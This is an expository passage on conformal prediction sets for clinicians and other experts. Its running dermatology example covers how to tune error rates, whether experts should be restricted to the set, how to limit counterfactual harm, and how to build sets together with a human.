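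Suppose the clinic wants 95% coverage, but only if the lists stay short. It decides to use an error rate of 0.05 if the highest of its 19 calibration scores is below 0.95, and 0.1 otherwise. Suppose also that the true diagnosis scores below 0.95 for exactly 95% of all patients. At an error rate of 0.05, the threshold is the highest calibration score. Whenever the clinic chooses this rate, the threshold is therefore below 0.95, and the lists include the true diagnosis for fewer than 95% of patients. Averaged over all the calibration sets that lead to this choice, coverage is about 90%, because the clinic chooses 0.05 only when its calibration photographs happen to be easy.

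Doctors could easily make the same mistake with individual patients by changing the error rate after seeing the prediction set. In *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) describe a physician who gets a list of seven diagnoses at 99% coverage and would prefer the list of three at 98%. They compare switching at that point to p-hacking, in which researchers adjust an analysis until its result looks significant.

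Straitouri and colleagues accept losing the standard coverage guarantee because their aim is accuracy. Their bound on accuracy does not use that guarantee and would also hold for other families of sets. In practice, over 100 random splits of the data, the chosen error rate barely changed, and coverage on new cases was close to the stated level and typically above it.

A clinic can tune the error rate and keep the coverage guarantee by choosing the rate on cases not used for training or calibration. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla (2023) mention such a three-way split in *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction*. It leaves fewer cases for training and calibration, and the average set size on the tuning cases may not exactly match the average for new patients.

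Sarkar and Kuchibhotla prefer to set the threshold with enough slack for all error rates at once. The calibration set estimates the coverage at every possible threshold, and the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far off all these estimates can be at once. With 1,000 independent calibration cases and 90% confidence, their formula gives a limit of 3.9 percentage points. For 90% coverage, the clinic would then use the 939th smallest score. If it fixed the rate in advance, the 913th would be enough for the same confidence. The higher threshold makes the lists longer, but it lets the clinic compare results at 80%, 90% and 95% coverage and keep whichever it likes.

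This works for a rate that the clinic picks from calibration data and applies to everyone, but not for one that a physician relaxes for a single patient because that patient's list is too long. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) provides a guarantee for such cases. The method divides a label's score by the average of the calibration scores, with that score included, and lists the label if the ratio is below 1/α, where α is the error rate. For the true label, exchangeability makes this ratio equal to 1 on average, so it can reach 10 in at most one case in ten. The error rate may then depend on the patient, and the guarantee is that the actual miss rate divided by the stated error rate is, on average, no more than 1.

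This makes the lists longer. Gauthier and colleagues describe the increase as generally slight, but it depends heavily on the scores. With the clinic's 19 calibration scores, the ratio can't exceed about 2.6 for any diagnosis. Excluding a diagnosis at an error rate of 0.1 requires a ratio of at least 10, so every list would contain all four diagnoses.

### Sets that no threshold can produce

Tuning the error rate finds the best threshold, but a threshold can only add labels in the order the classifier ranks them. De Toni and colleagues proved that the set that helps a human predict most accurately may not follow that ranking.

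Their example has three labels, which we can call A, B and C. The classifier correctly gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. When the true label is A, the expert guesses, giving each answer a third of the time. When it is B or C, she is right 60% of the time and otherwise answers A. Apart from the empty set, a conformal method can offer only {A}, {A, B} or {A, B, C}. The best of these is {A, B, C}, with an accuracy of 49%. The set {B, C} gives 60%. She is then always wrong when the true label is A, but always right when it is B or C, because she can no longer answer A. Coverage falls from 1 to 0.6, and the pick rate rises from 0.49 to 1.

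If A were melanoma, this set would leave out the most likely and most dangerous diagnosis because the dermatologist is bad at recognising it. The accuracy formula counts all mistakes equally, so no clinic should rely on it without also considering how much each mistake would harm the patient.

With four labels, the clinic could find the best set by trying all sixteen sets, but each extra label doubles the number. De Toni and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard by connecting it to the search for a clique, a group of points in a network that are all linked to one another. Suppose each point is a label, all labels are equally probable, and two labels are linked if the expert never confuses them. The largest clique is then the largest group of labels that she never mixes up, which is the best set. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee even an approximate answer within a factor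 smaller than the number of labels.

They therefore propose a greedy algorithm, which builds sets one label at a time. To estimate accuracy for a given set, it multiplies each label's probability by the pick rate that the expert would have if that label were true, and adds up the results. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Rank the labels by probability.
2. Take the top k labels, starting with k = 1. Begin with an empty set and repeatedly add whichever of these labels gives the highest estimated accuracy, until all k are in.
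3. Increase k by one and start again from an empty set. After the last round, return the best set found at any point.

Suppose the probabilities are 0.5 for melanoma, 0.3 for a mole and 0.2 for keratosis. The dermatologist can't tell melanoma from a mole in this kind of photograph and picks between them at random, but she never confuses either with keratosis. In the round with all three labels, the algorithm adds melanoma first, for an estimated accuracy of 0.50. Adding the mole next would lower this to 0.40, while adding keratosis raises it to 0.70, so the algorithm adds keratosis. Adding the mole last lowers the estimate to 0.60, so the algorithm returns "melanoma or keratosis". A probability threshold can't produce that list, because any threshold low enough to include keratosis also includes the mole.

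Each round ends with the top k labels, which is the set a threshold would give at that size. The greedy set therefore never has a lower estimated accuracy than a conformal set based on the same ranking. Its actual accuracy may still be lower if the probabilities or the choice model are wrong.

The algorithm can also miss better sets that leave out the most probable label. The estimated accuracy of a single label is its probability, so every round starts with the most probable label, and the final set always includes it. In the example with A, B and C, the algorithm would return all three labels, with 49% accuracy, instead of the better set of B and C. This may be an advantage for a clinic, since the list always includes the classifier's leading diagnosis.

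De Toni and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated experts, including one based on human answers to distorted photographs in 16 categories. At the lowest level of distortion, the algorithm's sets and the best conformal sets both gave 95.7% accuracy. At the highest level, accuracy was 87.4% with the algorithm's sets, 86.0% with the best conformal sets and 60.3% for people alone. The gains were larger on artificial tasks with many labels and weak experts. When there were 50 labels, the classifier was right half the time and the expert was the weakest tested, accuracy rose from 56.9% with the best conformal sets to 66.5% with the algorithm's sets.

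On the photographs and on the artificial tasks with ten labels, the algorithm did as well as a search through every possible set. In one of these artificial tasks, its sets were larger on average than those of the conformal methods, but for the four labels examined, they included both the true label and the expert's most common wrong answer only a third to half as often as theirs did.

Higher coverage did not always improve the expert's accuracy. In another artificial task, one type of conformal set contained the true label 64% of the time and the greedy sets 50%, but the expert was right slightly less often with the conformal sets (34%) than with the greedy ones (36%). The greedy algorithm has no error rate to set, so a clinic that uses it cannot control coverage.

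The comparison favored the conformal sets by using the error rate that turned out best on the test data, but it also favored the greedy algorithm by giving it the exact model used to simulate the expert's choices. On the photographs, the greedy algorithm's advantage over the best conformal sets was at most 1.4 percentage points. A mismatch between the model and a real person's choices could easily cancel that advantage.

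### The cost of considering a label

All these methods maximise accuracy without accounting for the mental effort a decision takes. Hullman and colleagues turn to economics for an alternative, the rational-inattention model, in which a person can learn more about her options, but doing so takes effort. She chooses how much to learn by weighing the expected value of a better decision against that effort. With a thousand possible labels, considering them all may take more effort than the right answer is worth, so it can be rational to check a few and accept some mistakes. A prediction set narrows the options for her so she can concentrate on the labels that remain, though in practice reading the set also takes some effort.

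How one measures effort affects which error rate looks best. The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that, for equally likely labels, grows by one unit each time the number of labels doubles. By this measure, cutting a list from 16 labels to 8 saves as much effort as cutting it from 2 to 1. Hullman and colleagues also describe effort as growing in proportion to the number of labels, so that going from 16 to 8 saves eight times as much as going from 2 to 1. The proportional measure is closer to the effort of a person who compares the photograph with each diagnosis in turn, and the penalty of 0.10 per label also assumes it.

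For some tasks, going from one label to two matters more than adding further labels. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) argues that any set with more than one label may require extra human work or a different workflow. Its method often cuts the share of such sets substantially, for example by 20%, while only slightly increasing the average set size.

If the dermatologist's time is fixed, the clinic can instead start by limiting the length of the list. In *Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025), Gauthier, Bach and Jordan set a maximum size and let the error rate vary from patient to patient. They estimate the average error rate from the calibration set by treating each case in turn as if it were new. The clinic can then decide whether lists of that length are safe enough. The guarantee is approximate, and it can be very weak because it depends on the same ratios of scores as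 before. With the clinic's 19 calibration scores and a limit of two labels, the dark patch would get the list "melanoma or mole" with a stated error rate of 0.41, while the ordinary method produces the same list at an error rate of 0.1.

One method for adaptive coverage explicitly weighs errors against set size. A neural network chooses the error rate for each case and is trained to minimise the set size plus λ times the error rate. If λ is 50, lowering the error rate by two percentage points is worth adding one label to the set. Choosing λ at least makes a clinic state how many extra labels it would have people read to avoid missing the correct one.

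### Measuring effort in practice

To decide how much weight to give effort, a clinic needs data on it. Time per photograph is the easiest to record. Straitouri and colleagues left measuring time for future work, and later experiments have measured response times for sets of different sizes. The clinic could also log which listed diagnoses the dermatologist opens to see comparison pictures. This would show whether she considers every diagnosis or stops early.

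In medicine, follow-up tests may cost more than the doctor's time spent reading the prediction set. Hullman and colleagues suggest modelling diagnosis as a two-stage decision in which the doctor can first pay for more information. The number of labels is a poor guide to this cost, because two sets of the same size can call for different tests. A set of "melanoma or mole" probably leads to a biopsy, while "mole or keratosis" names two harmless conditions and may need no test.

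The choice model also predicts the dermatologist's mistakes from the true diagnosis alone, as if every melanoma were equally difficult. If she struggles with the same photographs as the classifier, she will pick the right diagnosis from long lists less often than predicted, which may be one reason why the model overestimates real people's accuracy. When Straitouri and colleagues used separate confusion matrices for easy, medium and hard photographs, estimated accuracy on CIFAR-10H fell slightly, to between 98.1% and 98.7%. A confusion matrix from unaided work also can't show how having the lists will change the way she works, for instance if she grows careless about short ones.

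Hullman and colleagues caution against searching for the best coverage level by experiment without asking how people use the sets. A level that works best in one study may fail after a small change in the task or the users. For example, an error rate tuned for an experienced dermatologist may not suit a trainee, who may confuse different diagnoses and need different sets.

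## Whether the human may answer outside the set

The accuracy formula, coverage times pick rate, holds only under restricted choice. Under free choice, the dermatologist can also be right when the correct diagnosis is missing from the list, but she may reject a list that contains it and give a wrong diagnosis. Whether free or restricted choice produces more correct diagnoses depends on how well she can tell whether the list contains the right one.

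### The argument for each rule

An expert shown a single predicted label benefits only if she knows when to trust it. Researchers have tried to help by showing confidence levels or explanations, or by improving calibration, but De Toni and colleagues describe the results so far as inconclusive. The case for restricting the expert to the prediction set is that she no longer has to make this judgement. Straitouri and colleagues argue that the designer also controls how often the set misleads her, since that is the set's error rate. If she may answer outside the set, no one controls this, because it depends on when she follows the set.

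If the dermatologist must choose from the list, she can't correct it when it is incomplete, even if she would have recognised the missing diagnosis at a glance. Letting her answer outside the list solves this, but she then has to judge when to trust the list, which the restriction was meant to spare her.

### When leaving the set pays

Suppose that whenever the dermatologist picks a diagnosis from the list under free choice, she picks the same one she would if restricted to it. Free choice then changes whether her answer is correct in only two kinds of case. It makes her right when the list omits the true diagnosis and she supplies it, and wrong when she answers outside a list from which she would otherwise have chosen the true diagnosis. Free choice is more accurate if the first kind of case is more common.

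The table gives an invented example with 1,000 patients, 90% coverage and a pick rate of 90%.

| | List contains the diagnosis | List lacks it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct under restricted choice | 810 | 0 | 810 |
| Change when she may leave the list | −35 | +30 | −5 |
| Correct under free choice | 775 | 30 | 805 |

She rescues 30% of the patients whose diagnosis is missing and loses fewer than 4% of the others, which looks like good judgement. She still ends up with five fewer correct diagnoses, because lists that contain the diagnosis are nine times as common as lists that lack it. If she had lost 20 cases instead of 35, free choice would have won by 820 to 810. In general, free choice is better when

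share rescued / share lost > coverage / (1 − coverage)

The right-hand side is 4 at 80% coverage, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%, so she has to be more selective about answering outside the lists as they become more reliable. Doing so can also help fewer patients, at most ten in a thousand at 99% coverage.

### An experiment with both rules

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compared the rules on 1,200 distorted photographs from sixteen everyday categories, such as chair, knife, truck, elephant and bird. Unaided, people were right 76.0% of the time. The classifier, the image-recognition network VGG-19 with some extra training for this task, was right 84.8% of the time. The researchers used 120 of the photographs for calibration and the other 1,080 for evaluation.

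The researchers prepared every list that a conformal method could produce from this classifier and calibration set. Each photograph had sixteen lists, running from the top label alone to all sixteen labels, for a total of 19,200 pairs of a photograph and a list. They then recruited 2,751 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and collected 194,407 answers, about 71 per person. Under restricted choice, the multiple-choice question offered only the labels on the list. Under free choice, the researchers encouraged people to use the list but let them select "Other" to pick any remaining label. Because they had answers for every possible list, the researchers could calculate accuracy at any error rate without running a new trial.

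Restricted choice gave higher accuracy than free choice at every error rate that might reasonably be chosen. The researchers plot accuracy against error rate for both rules, and the restricted curve is higher throughout that range, so choosing a different error rate for free choice would not have reversed the result. The curves converge only at very high error rates, where most lists are empty. Both rules let people choose from all sixteen labels when a list is empty, so accuracy returns to that of people working alone.

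To explain the gap, the researchers counted how often people with free choice were right when the list lacked the true label, and how often they were wrong when the list contained it. The second count was consistently higher. However, it overstates what people lost by leaving the list, because some of the wrong answers came from people who chose a wrong label from the list, which they could also have done under restriction. The accuracy curves are therefore stronger evidence.

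### Learning the best error rate from real answers

The same study used people's actual answers to search for the best error rate, whereas earlier work had picked it using a model of human choice. With 120 calibration photographs, there are 120 error rates to compare. Each round, the system picks one of them, builds a list for a new case, and records whether the user answers correctly. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines while paying for every pull. The regret is the average number of correct answers lost while learning, compared with using the best error rate from the start.

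An ordinary bandit method learns about one error rate per round. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's method learns about many at once, because conformal lists for the same case are nested (a lower error rate only adds labels) and because it assumes counterfactual monotonicity. Under this assumption, if a person would answer correctly from one list, the same person would, with everything else unchanged, also answer correctly from any shorter list inside it that still contains the true label. A person who would fail with the shorter list would therefore also fail with the longer one.

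Suppose the dark patch is a mole, and the system gives the dermatologist a list of three diagnoses: melanoma, mole and keratosis. The table shows what her answer implies about the other lists the system could have given her.

| List | If she correctly answers "mole" | If she answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | Wrong | Wrong |
| Melanoma, mole | Right | Unknown |
| Melanoma, mole, keratosis (shown) | Right | Wrong |
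| All four | Unknown | Wrong |

The first row needs no assumption, because restricted choice prevents her from giving an answer that is missing from the list. That inference would fail if she could choose freely, so restricting her choice also makes the error rate easier to learn.

The search, called counterfactual successive elimination, works as follows:

1. Among the error rates that still lack a result in the current sweep, try the middle one on a new case.
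2. Use the answer to fill in results for other error rates. This settles at least about half of those remaining.
3. Repeat until every error rate has a result. With 120 candidates this takes about seven cases, where an ordinary method needs 120.
4. Calculate each rate's average success and a margin of error, √(2 ln T / n), where T is the planned number of rounds and n is the number of results for that rate. Discard any rate whose average plus margin is below another rate's average minus margin.
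5. Start a new sweep with the surviving rates.

After t rounds, ordinary successive elimination has regret of at most order √(m t log T), where m is the number of candidate error rates. The new method reduces this bound to √(t log m log T). The researchers call this an exponential improvement because it replaces m with log m. For 120 candidates, the bound is about four times smaller, ignoring constants.

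Because the researchers had answers for every list, they could replay the search exactly as it would have run. They compared six algorithms over 1,080 rounds, repeating each 30 times, and the two that used counterfactual monotonicity clearly had the lowest regret. The better of the two was a variant of UCB1, a standard method that always tries the option with the highest plausible success rate. However, the proof of low regret covers only the elimination method. Both algorithms also found error rates that made people more accurate than the rate from the older model of human choice did.

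Elimination discards bad error rates much faster than it separates good ones. Even if a rate had a result from all 1,080 rounds, its margin would still be about 11 percentage points. A clinic that wants a single number would do better with the UCB1 variant.

No experiment can verify counterfactual monotonicity, because no one can answer the same case twice under identical conditions. The researchers could test only a weaker version, that people are right more often, on average, with a shorter list that contains the true label. This held except on the easiest photographs, where people were nearly always right anyway. The stronger assumption may sometimes fail, for instance when an extra label prompts someone to look at a feature they had overlooked. To see how much this would matter, the researchers shuffled right and wrong answers among the lists that contained the true label. Even when they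 did this for every photograph, the UCB1 variant found an error rate that gave accuracy only 3.8% below the best available.

A clinic would also need to learn the true diagnosis after each round, which may take weeks and may never happen for patients who have no biopsy. Regret here means extra misdiagnoses, so running the search on archived photographs with confirmed diagnoses seems safer than running it on current patients.

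### Experts who know more than the model

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge that their experiment covered only one task and included no specialists, and they call for studies with experts such as doctors. Their study cost £7,150 and would have cost far more with specialists.

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game in which they tried to contain a wildfire on a grid of 100 squares. At each step, an AI agent limited which burning squares the player could put out. At the best setting, players scored about 30% better than people without the system and 2.3% better than the agent on its own. The study did not test letting players ignore the limits, so it shows that restricting choices can help, but not that enforcing the limits works better than making them optional.

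In both experiments, people had the same information as the model, and the model was better at the task. A dermatologist can have information the model lacks, because she can touch the patch and the patient may tell her that it has doubled in size since the spring. Hullman and colleagues call such facts private signals and point out that a guarantee based only on the model's information may be wrong from the expert's point of view. De Toni and colleagues remark that if the human has no extra information, one may question whether combining human and model is worthwhile.

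A dermatologist restricted to the list can still use private information to choose between melanoma and a mole, but that information is useless if it points to a diagnosis that isn't on the list. Suppose 5% of patients bring important information that the photograph does not show, and the list contains the true diagnosis for only half of them. Overall coverage can still be 90% if it is about 92% for everyone else. By the break-even formula, leaving the list helps the 5% if the dermatologist rescues a larger share of cases than she loses. For the other patients, the share rescued would have to be about twelve times the share lost, so a single rule for all patients serves one of the groups badly.

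A study of bail judges suggests that experts often fail to recognise the cases in which their extra information matters. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) examined judges in a US city who received an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant and could overrule it. The judges also saw information that the algorithm did not use, such as details of the current charges and the defendant's mental health. When they overruled the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it, and most did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to overrule. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

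*Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that judges overruled 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. The misconduct rate among the defendants they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same share. The weaker judges released fewer people after hearing an unrelated case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent felony. The stronger judges did not, and they paid more attention to relevant facts that the algorithm did not consider, such as drug use and ability to pay bail.

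These judges had only two options, so the study doesn't show how people use lists, but it weakens the assumption that professional expertise and extra information are enough to make free choice the better rule. The two groups of judges had similar years of experience, which suggests that a clinic can't use seniority to decide which doctors should have free choice. It would have to measure how well each doctor does when departing from the list.

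Other evidence is mixed on whether letting people depart from a model's advice reduces bias or adds to it. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, cites child-protection staff who narrowed racial disparities by adjusting how they responded to an algorithm's risk scores. It also cites judges in Kentucky who were more likely to overrule a low risk score when the defendant was Black.

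The experiments support restricting people to the set when the model is more accurate than they are and both see the same information, as in routine image labelling. No experiment has yet compared the two rules for specialists who examine the patient in person.

### Responsibility and the need for an override

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compare restricted choice to aircraft systems that prevent pilots from taking certain actions. Straitouri and colleagues had made the same comparison in their first paper on the subject and added that the expert should still be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances. None of the experiments on restricted choice included such a switch, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

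There are good reasons to let clinicians answer outside the set. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, found that restricting people to the set always made them get some cases wrong that they would have got right alone, unless every set contained all the possible answers. Organisations also keep people involved partly so that someone can respond when conditions change. If a new camera makes the classifier unreliable, the sets will omit the true diagnosis more often, and a rule against answering outside them would stop the dermatologist from correcting these errors when her judgement is most valuable.

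Restricting the human to the set also changes who is responsible for a mistake. Hullman and colleagues note that a healthcare organisation may keep a doctor in charge of decisions for reasons of liability. But a dermatologist who receives a list with a single diagnosis, and may not reject it, has made no decision, so it would be unfair to hold her responsible for the result. Because the clinic chose an error rate knowing that some lists would omit the true diagnosis, it should answer for those errors, at least where she had no way to object.

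If a clinician can override the prediction set whenever she disagrees with it, she effectively has free choice, with the same risk of introducing more errors than she corrects. The clinic could instead allow overrides only in circumstances it defines in advance, such as a damaged photograph or a physical examination finding that the classifier never received. It could also ask her to record the best answer in the set before she overrides it. Once the true diagnosis is known, the clinic can compare her two answers and count how many errors the overrides corrected and how many they introduced. It should narrow the conditions for an override if more errors were introduced than corrected, and can relax them if more were corrected.

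## Keeping a set from spoiling correct human judgements

Suppose the dermatologist would recognise a patient's keratosis at a glance, but the classifier gives keratosis a probability of only 0.10, so the list contains only melanoma and mole. Under restricted choice, she has to pick one of them. The list makes her misdiagnose a case she would have got right alone, which researchers call counterfactual harm.

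A clinic can easily overlook such cases, because average accuracy can rise while they continue. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 patients.

| | List contains the diagnosis | List lacks it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |
| Correct when she works alone | 730 | 40 | 770 |
| Correct when she must use the list | 850 | 0 | 850 |

Accuracy rises from 77% to 85% because the dermatologist gains 120 correct diagnoses among the patients whose diagnosis is on the list and loses 40 among the others. Doctors do not usually judge such a trade-off by the net gain alone. In their 2024 work on harm, Straitouri and colleagues start from the principle "first, do no harm" and offer a way to keep the losses below a limit the clinic chooses.

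### Why nobody can count the harm directly

Their definition compares two answers by the same person to the same case. It treats her answer as determined by the case, her characteristics, such as her experience, and the list of labels she sees. A list causes harm if she is right when shown all the labels, which amounts to working alone, but would be wrong if shown that list instead, with the case and her characteristics unchanged. The harm of a given threshold is the share of all cases in which this happens.

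The clinic can observe a dermatologist's diagnosis of a photograph with the list or without it, but not both, because a dermatologist who has already diagnosed the photograph alone can't see it afresh with a list. Questions about what would have happened otherwise are on the third and highest level of computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, and data can't answer them without further assumptions.

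Even a trial with two comparable groups of patients would not show exactly how many patients the lists harmed. In the example, it would produce the totals in the table. She made 70 wrong diagnoses from lists containing the right one, and the totals do not show how many of these she would have got right without a list. It could be none or all 70, so the lists could have harmed anywhere from 40 to 110 patients.

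Richens and colleagues had earlier defined harm by starting from the answer a person gives with the system and comparing it with the answer she would have given alone. To apply their definition, a clinic would have to use the lists on patients to learn how many the lists harm. Straitouri and colleagues start from the unaided answer, which the clinic can collect before it shows anyone a list.

### Estimating harm from unaided answers

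Counterfactual monotonicity, the assumption that shortening a list never spoils a right answer as long as the truth stays on it, closes the gap. Working alone means choosing from the longest possible list. Anyone who is right alone would then also be right with every shorter list that contains the truth, so harm occurs only when the list omits it:

harm = share of cases that she gets right alone and whose true answer is missing from the list

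In the example, this is 40 in 1,000. The clinic can calculate it for any threshold from the classifier's scores, the true diagnoses, and the dermatologist's unaided answers.

No experiment can confirm that assumption, so Straitouri and colleagues also use a weaker, testable version called interventional monotonicity, which concerns only how often people are right on average. In the answers collected by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, it also held for each true label separately, except on very easy photographs.

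Under the weaker assumption, 40 becomes the minimum number of patients harmed. Of the 920 patients whose diagnosis is on the list, the dermatologist misdiagnoses 190 when working alone, and no more than that on average when using the list. At worst, she would have got all the patients she misdiagnoses with the list in this group right alone, so harm is at most 40 + 190 = 230 patients.

This upper bound is very loose. A list of all four diagnoses changes nothing, so it harms nobody, yet its bound is also 230, the number of patients she misdiagnoses on her own. To get a useful limit on harm, a clinic therefore has to rely on the stronger assumption, which it can't test.

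### Setting a limit

Ordinary conformal calibration limits how often the true answer is missing. Conformal risk control extends the idea to other losses, provided that they have a maximum and never increase as the lists get longer. Harm meets both conditions under counterfactual monotonicity. For each calibration photograph, the clinic needs the true diagnosis and the one that the dermatologist gave alone. It then chooses the lowest threshold, and so the shortest lists, for which

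(harmed cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

where n is the number of calibration photographs. The added 1 treats the next patient as harmed, which is the worst case. With 99 photographs and a limit of 5%, the lists may omit the true diagnosis in at most four cases that she got right alone. Exchangeability makes the next patient equally likely to be any of the hundred, so the chance of harm is at most 5%. A limit of 1% allows no harmed case among the 99, and with fewer photographs only the full list would do.

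Ordinary calibration with an error rate of 0.05 would also allow four omissions among 99 photographs, but it counts all omissions, including those in cases she would have got wrong anyway. It therefore already keeps harm below 5% if monotonicity holds. Controlling harm directly allows shorter lists. If she would get half of the cases with omissions right alone, the lists can omit the correct diagnosis in about eight cases instead of four.

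The formula counts every spoiled diagnosis equally, though missing a melanoma is much worse than mistaking a mole for a keratosis. Straitouri and colleagues leave weighting for future work, but it looks like a small step. A weighted loss would still shrink as the lists grow, and the largest weight would replace the added 1 in the formula. Straitouri and colleagues also warn that a limit on average harm may hide large differences between demographic groups. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), which applies harm limits to clinical actions as well as to sets, includes explicit reporting for subgroups.

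### What the limit costs in accuracy

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on the distorted photographs in sixteen categories. They had 32,431 unaided answers from 145 people, and they used the choice model from their earlier work to predict how accurate people would be with lists. On the hardest photographs they used, people alone were right 77.1% of the time, and the five classifiers were right between 69.1% and 84.6% of the time. For every classifier, the threshold that gave the highest accuracy exceeded a 1% limit on harm.

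The conflict between accuracy and harm was small, however. Accuracy was highest at thresholds that caused close to 1% harm, and larger calibration sets let the method accept such thresholds more often. The trade-off was minimal on two sets of less distorted photographs, where people alone were right 86% and 90% of the time.

Another of their figures lets us estimate the harm from going much further towards automation. With VGG-19, the most accurate classifier on the hardest photographs, the upper bound on harm was about 23% at every threshold, which is also the share of photographs that people got wrong alone. These two percentages can match only if people were right about roughly half of the photographs whose true label was missing. Showing only the classifier's top label omits the true label 15.4% of the time, so it would harm about 8% of cases. Accuracy would be 84.6%, which is better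 than people alone but below the peak.

The researchers repeated the test using answers that real participants had chosen from lists. Accuracy again traded off against harm. Only the accuracy figures in this second test come from people using lists. The harm figures in both tests are estimates that assume monotonicity. Both tests used the same collection of everyday photographs, and nobody has yet measured the trade-off with doctors and patients.

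### Letting the human list answers first

A different way to protect the dermatologist's correct judgements is to record them before she sees any output from the model. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, the human proposes a set of answers and the model edits it, removing some labels and adding others. The edited set has to meet two requirements:

- If the human's set contained the true answer, the edited set loses it with probability at most ε.
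- If the human's set missed the true answer, the edited set recovers it with probability at least 1 − δ.

The first requirement limits counterfactual harm. The researchers call the second requirement complementarity, which usually means that a human and model are more accurate together than either is alone. Both requirements are about what the final set contains, so they don't guarantee that anyone picks the right answer from it. Both also apply to conditional rates, so if the human's sets contain the truth 80% of the time, an ε of 0.05 allows harm in up to 4% of all cases.

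The smallest sets that meet both requirements use one score and two thresholds, one for labels the human proposed and one for all other labels. Two thresholds are needed because labels the human proposed can only help to meet the first requirement, and other labels can only help to meet the second. Adding the most probable labels of the relevant kind first meets each requirement with the smallest sets, as with a single probability cut-off.

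Calibration needs labelled photographs for which the dermatologist has written down her own list:

1. Separate the photographs on which her list contained the true diagnosis from those on which it did not.
2. In the first group, rank the scores of the true diagnoses and find the threshold b in the usual way, with ε as the error rate.
3. In the second group, find the threshold a in the same way, with δ as the error rate.
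4. For a new photograph, keep each of her diagnoses that scores at or below b, and add each other diagnosis that scores at or below a.

Suppose that b is 0.95 and a is 0.60. A diagnosis she proposed then stays on the list if its probability is at least 0.05, and any other diagnosis joins the list if its probability is at least 0.40. For the dark patch, the probabilities are 0.46 for melanoma, 0.41 for a mole, 0.10 for keratosis and 0.03 for carcinoma. She proposes "mole or carcinoma". The mole stays, carcinoma drops off and melanoma joins, so the final list is "melanoma or mole". Keratosis stays off because its probability is below 0.40, although it would have been on the list if she had proposed it.

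Each guarantee depends on the number of calibration cases in its own group, and a good dermatologist leaves few in the second. If her lists contain the truth for 900 of 1,000 calibration photographs, only 100 are left to set a. With a recovery target of 70%, the actual recovery rate would have a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points across calibration sets.

### Results with stored and synthetic human sets

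The researchers tested the method on the same distorted photographs, with VGG-19 as the model, and on synthetic patient records, with language models choosing among possible diagnoses. The table compares coverage and average set size. The number of labels in the first column is the size of the human's set.

| Task, model and human set | Human alone | Edited set | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily distorted photographs, one label | 72.5%, size 1.00 | 88.2%, size 1.36 | 88.3%, size 1.48 |
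| Heavily distorted photographs, two labels | 80.1%, size 2.00 | 90.2%, size 1.49 | 90.7%, size 1.65 |
| Patient records, GPT-5, one label | 71%, size 1.00 | 91%, size 1.59 | 91%, size 1.76 |
| Patient records, GPT-5, two labels | 87%, size 1.95 | 93%, size 1.65 | 93%, size 1.95 |
| Patient records, GPT-4o, one label | 71%, size 1.00 | 90%, size 2.84 | 88%, size 4.64 |
| Patient records, GPT-4o, two labels | 87%, size 1.95 | 93%, size 3.14 | 90%, size 9.12 |

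The edited sets contained the correct label more often than the human sets in every row, and they were smaller than the model's own sets at similar coverage. With GPT-4o, the weaker language model, the edited sets had more labels than the human had proposed. Human input helped more on less distorted photographs. Starting from one human label, the edited sets reached 97.6% coverage and averaged 1.43 labels, while the model alone needed 2.27.

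For the heavily distorted photographs, the targets were to keep 95% of the true labels that the human set contained and recover 70% of those it missed. (The results list 0.70 as δ, but the reported coverage fits only if it is the recovery rate, since 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90.)

In these tests, no person proposed a set or saw an edited one. For each photograph, the researchers merged the stored answers of about seven people on average and took the one or two most common labels. The "human" diagnoses came from the rule-based system used to create the synthetic records. In a third test, on predicting crime rates, the researchers simulated the human by adding noise to the true answer. The fixed length of the sets also makes the comparison with the human alone too favourable to the method, because a real dermatologist would not name two diagnoses for a photograph that plainly shows one.

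High recovery rates with short lists are possible only if the model tends to be right where the human is wrong. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) analyses this dependence for the broader aim of outperforming both human and model, and finds that the gain depends on how their errors are correlated as well as on accuracy. Current models did not meet the necessary conditions on a range of real forecasting tasks, and prompts meant to make their errors differ from people's had little effect. A clinic should therefore measure how often its classifier gives the true diagnosis a high probability when the dermatologist's own list omits it.

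### Following a human whose habits change

Calibration on past cases assumes that the dermatologist will keep making lists the same way. Once she learns that the model catches rare cancers, she may stop listing them, or write longer lists because she expects the model to trim them. Her new lists are then no longer exchangeable with the old ones.

*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* handles this with an online version that adjusts the thresholds whenever a true answer becomes known. If her list contained the true answer, only b changes. It rises by η(1 − ε) if the edited set dropped that answer and falls by ηε if the set kept it, where η is a step size. With ε at 0.05 and η at 0.1, each dropped answer raises b by 0.095 and each kept answer lowers it by 0.005, so b stays level when the set keeps 19 true answers for every one it drops. If her list missed the true answer, a changes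 by the same rule, with δ in place of ε.

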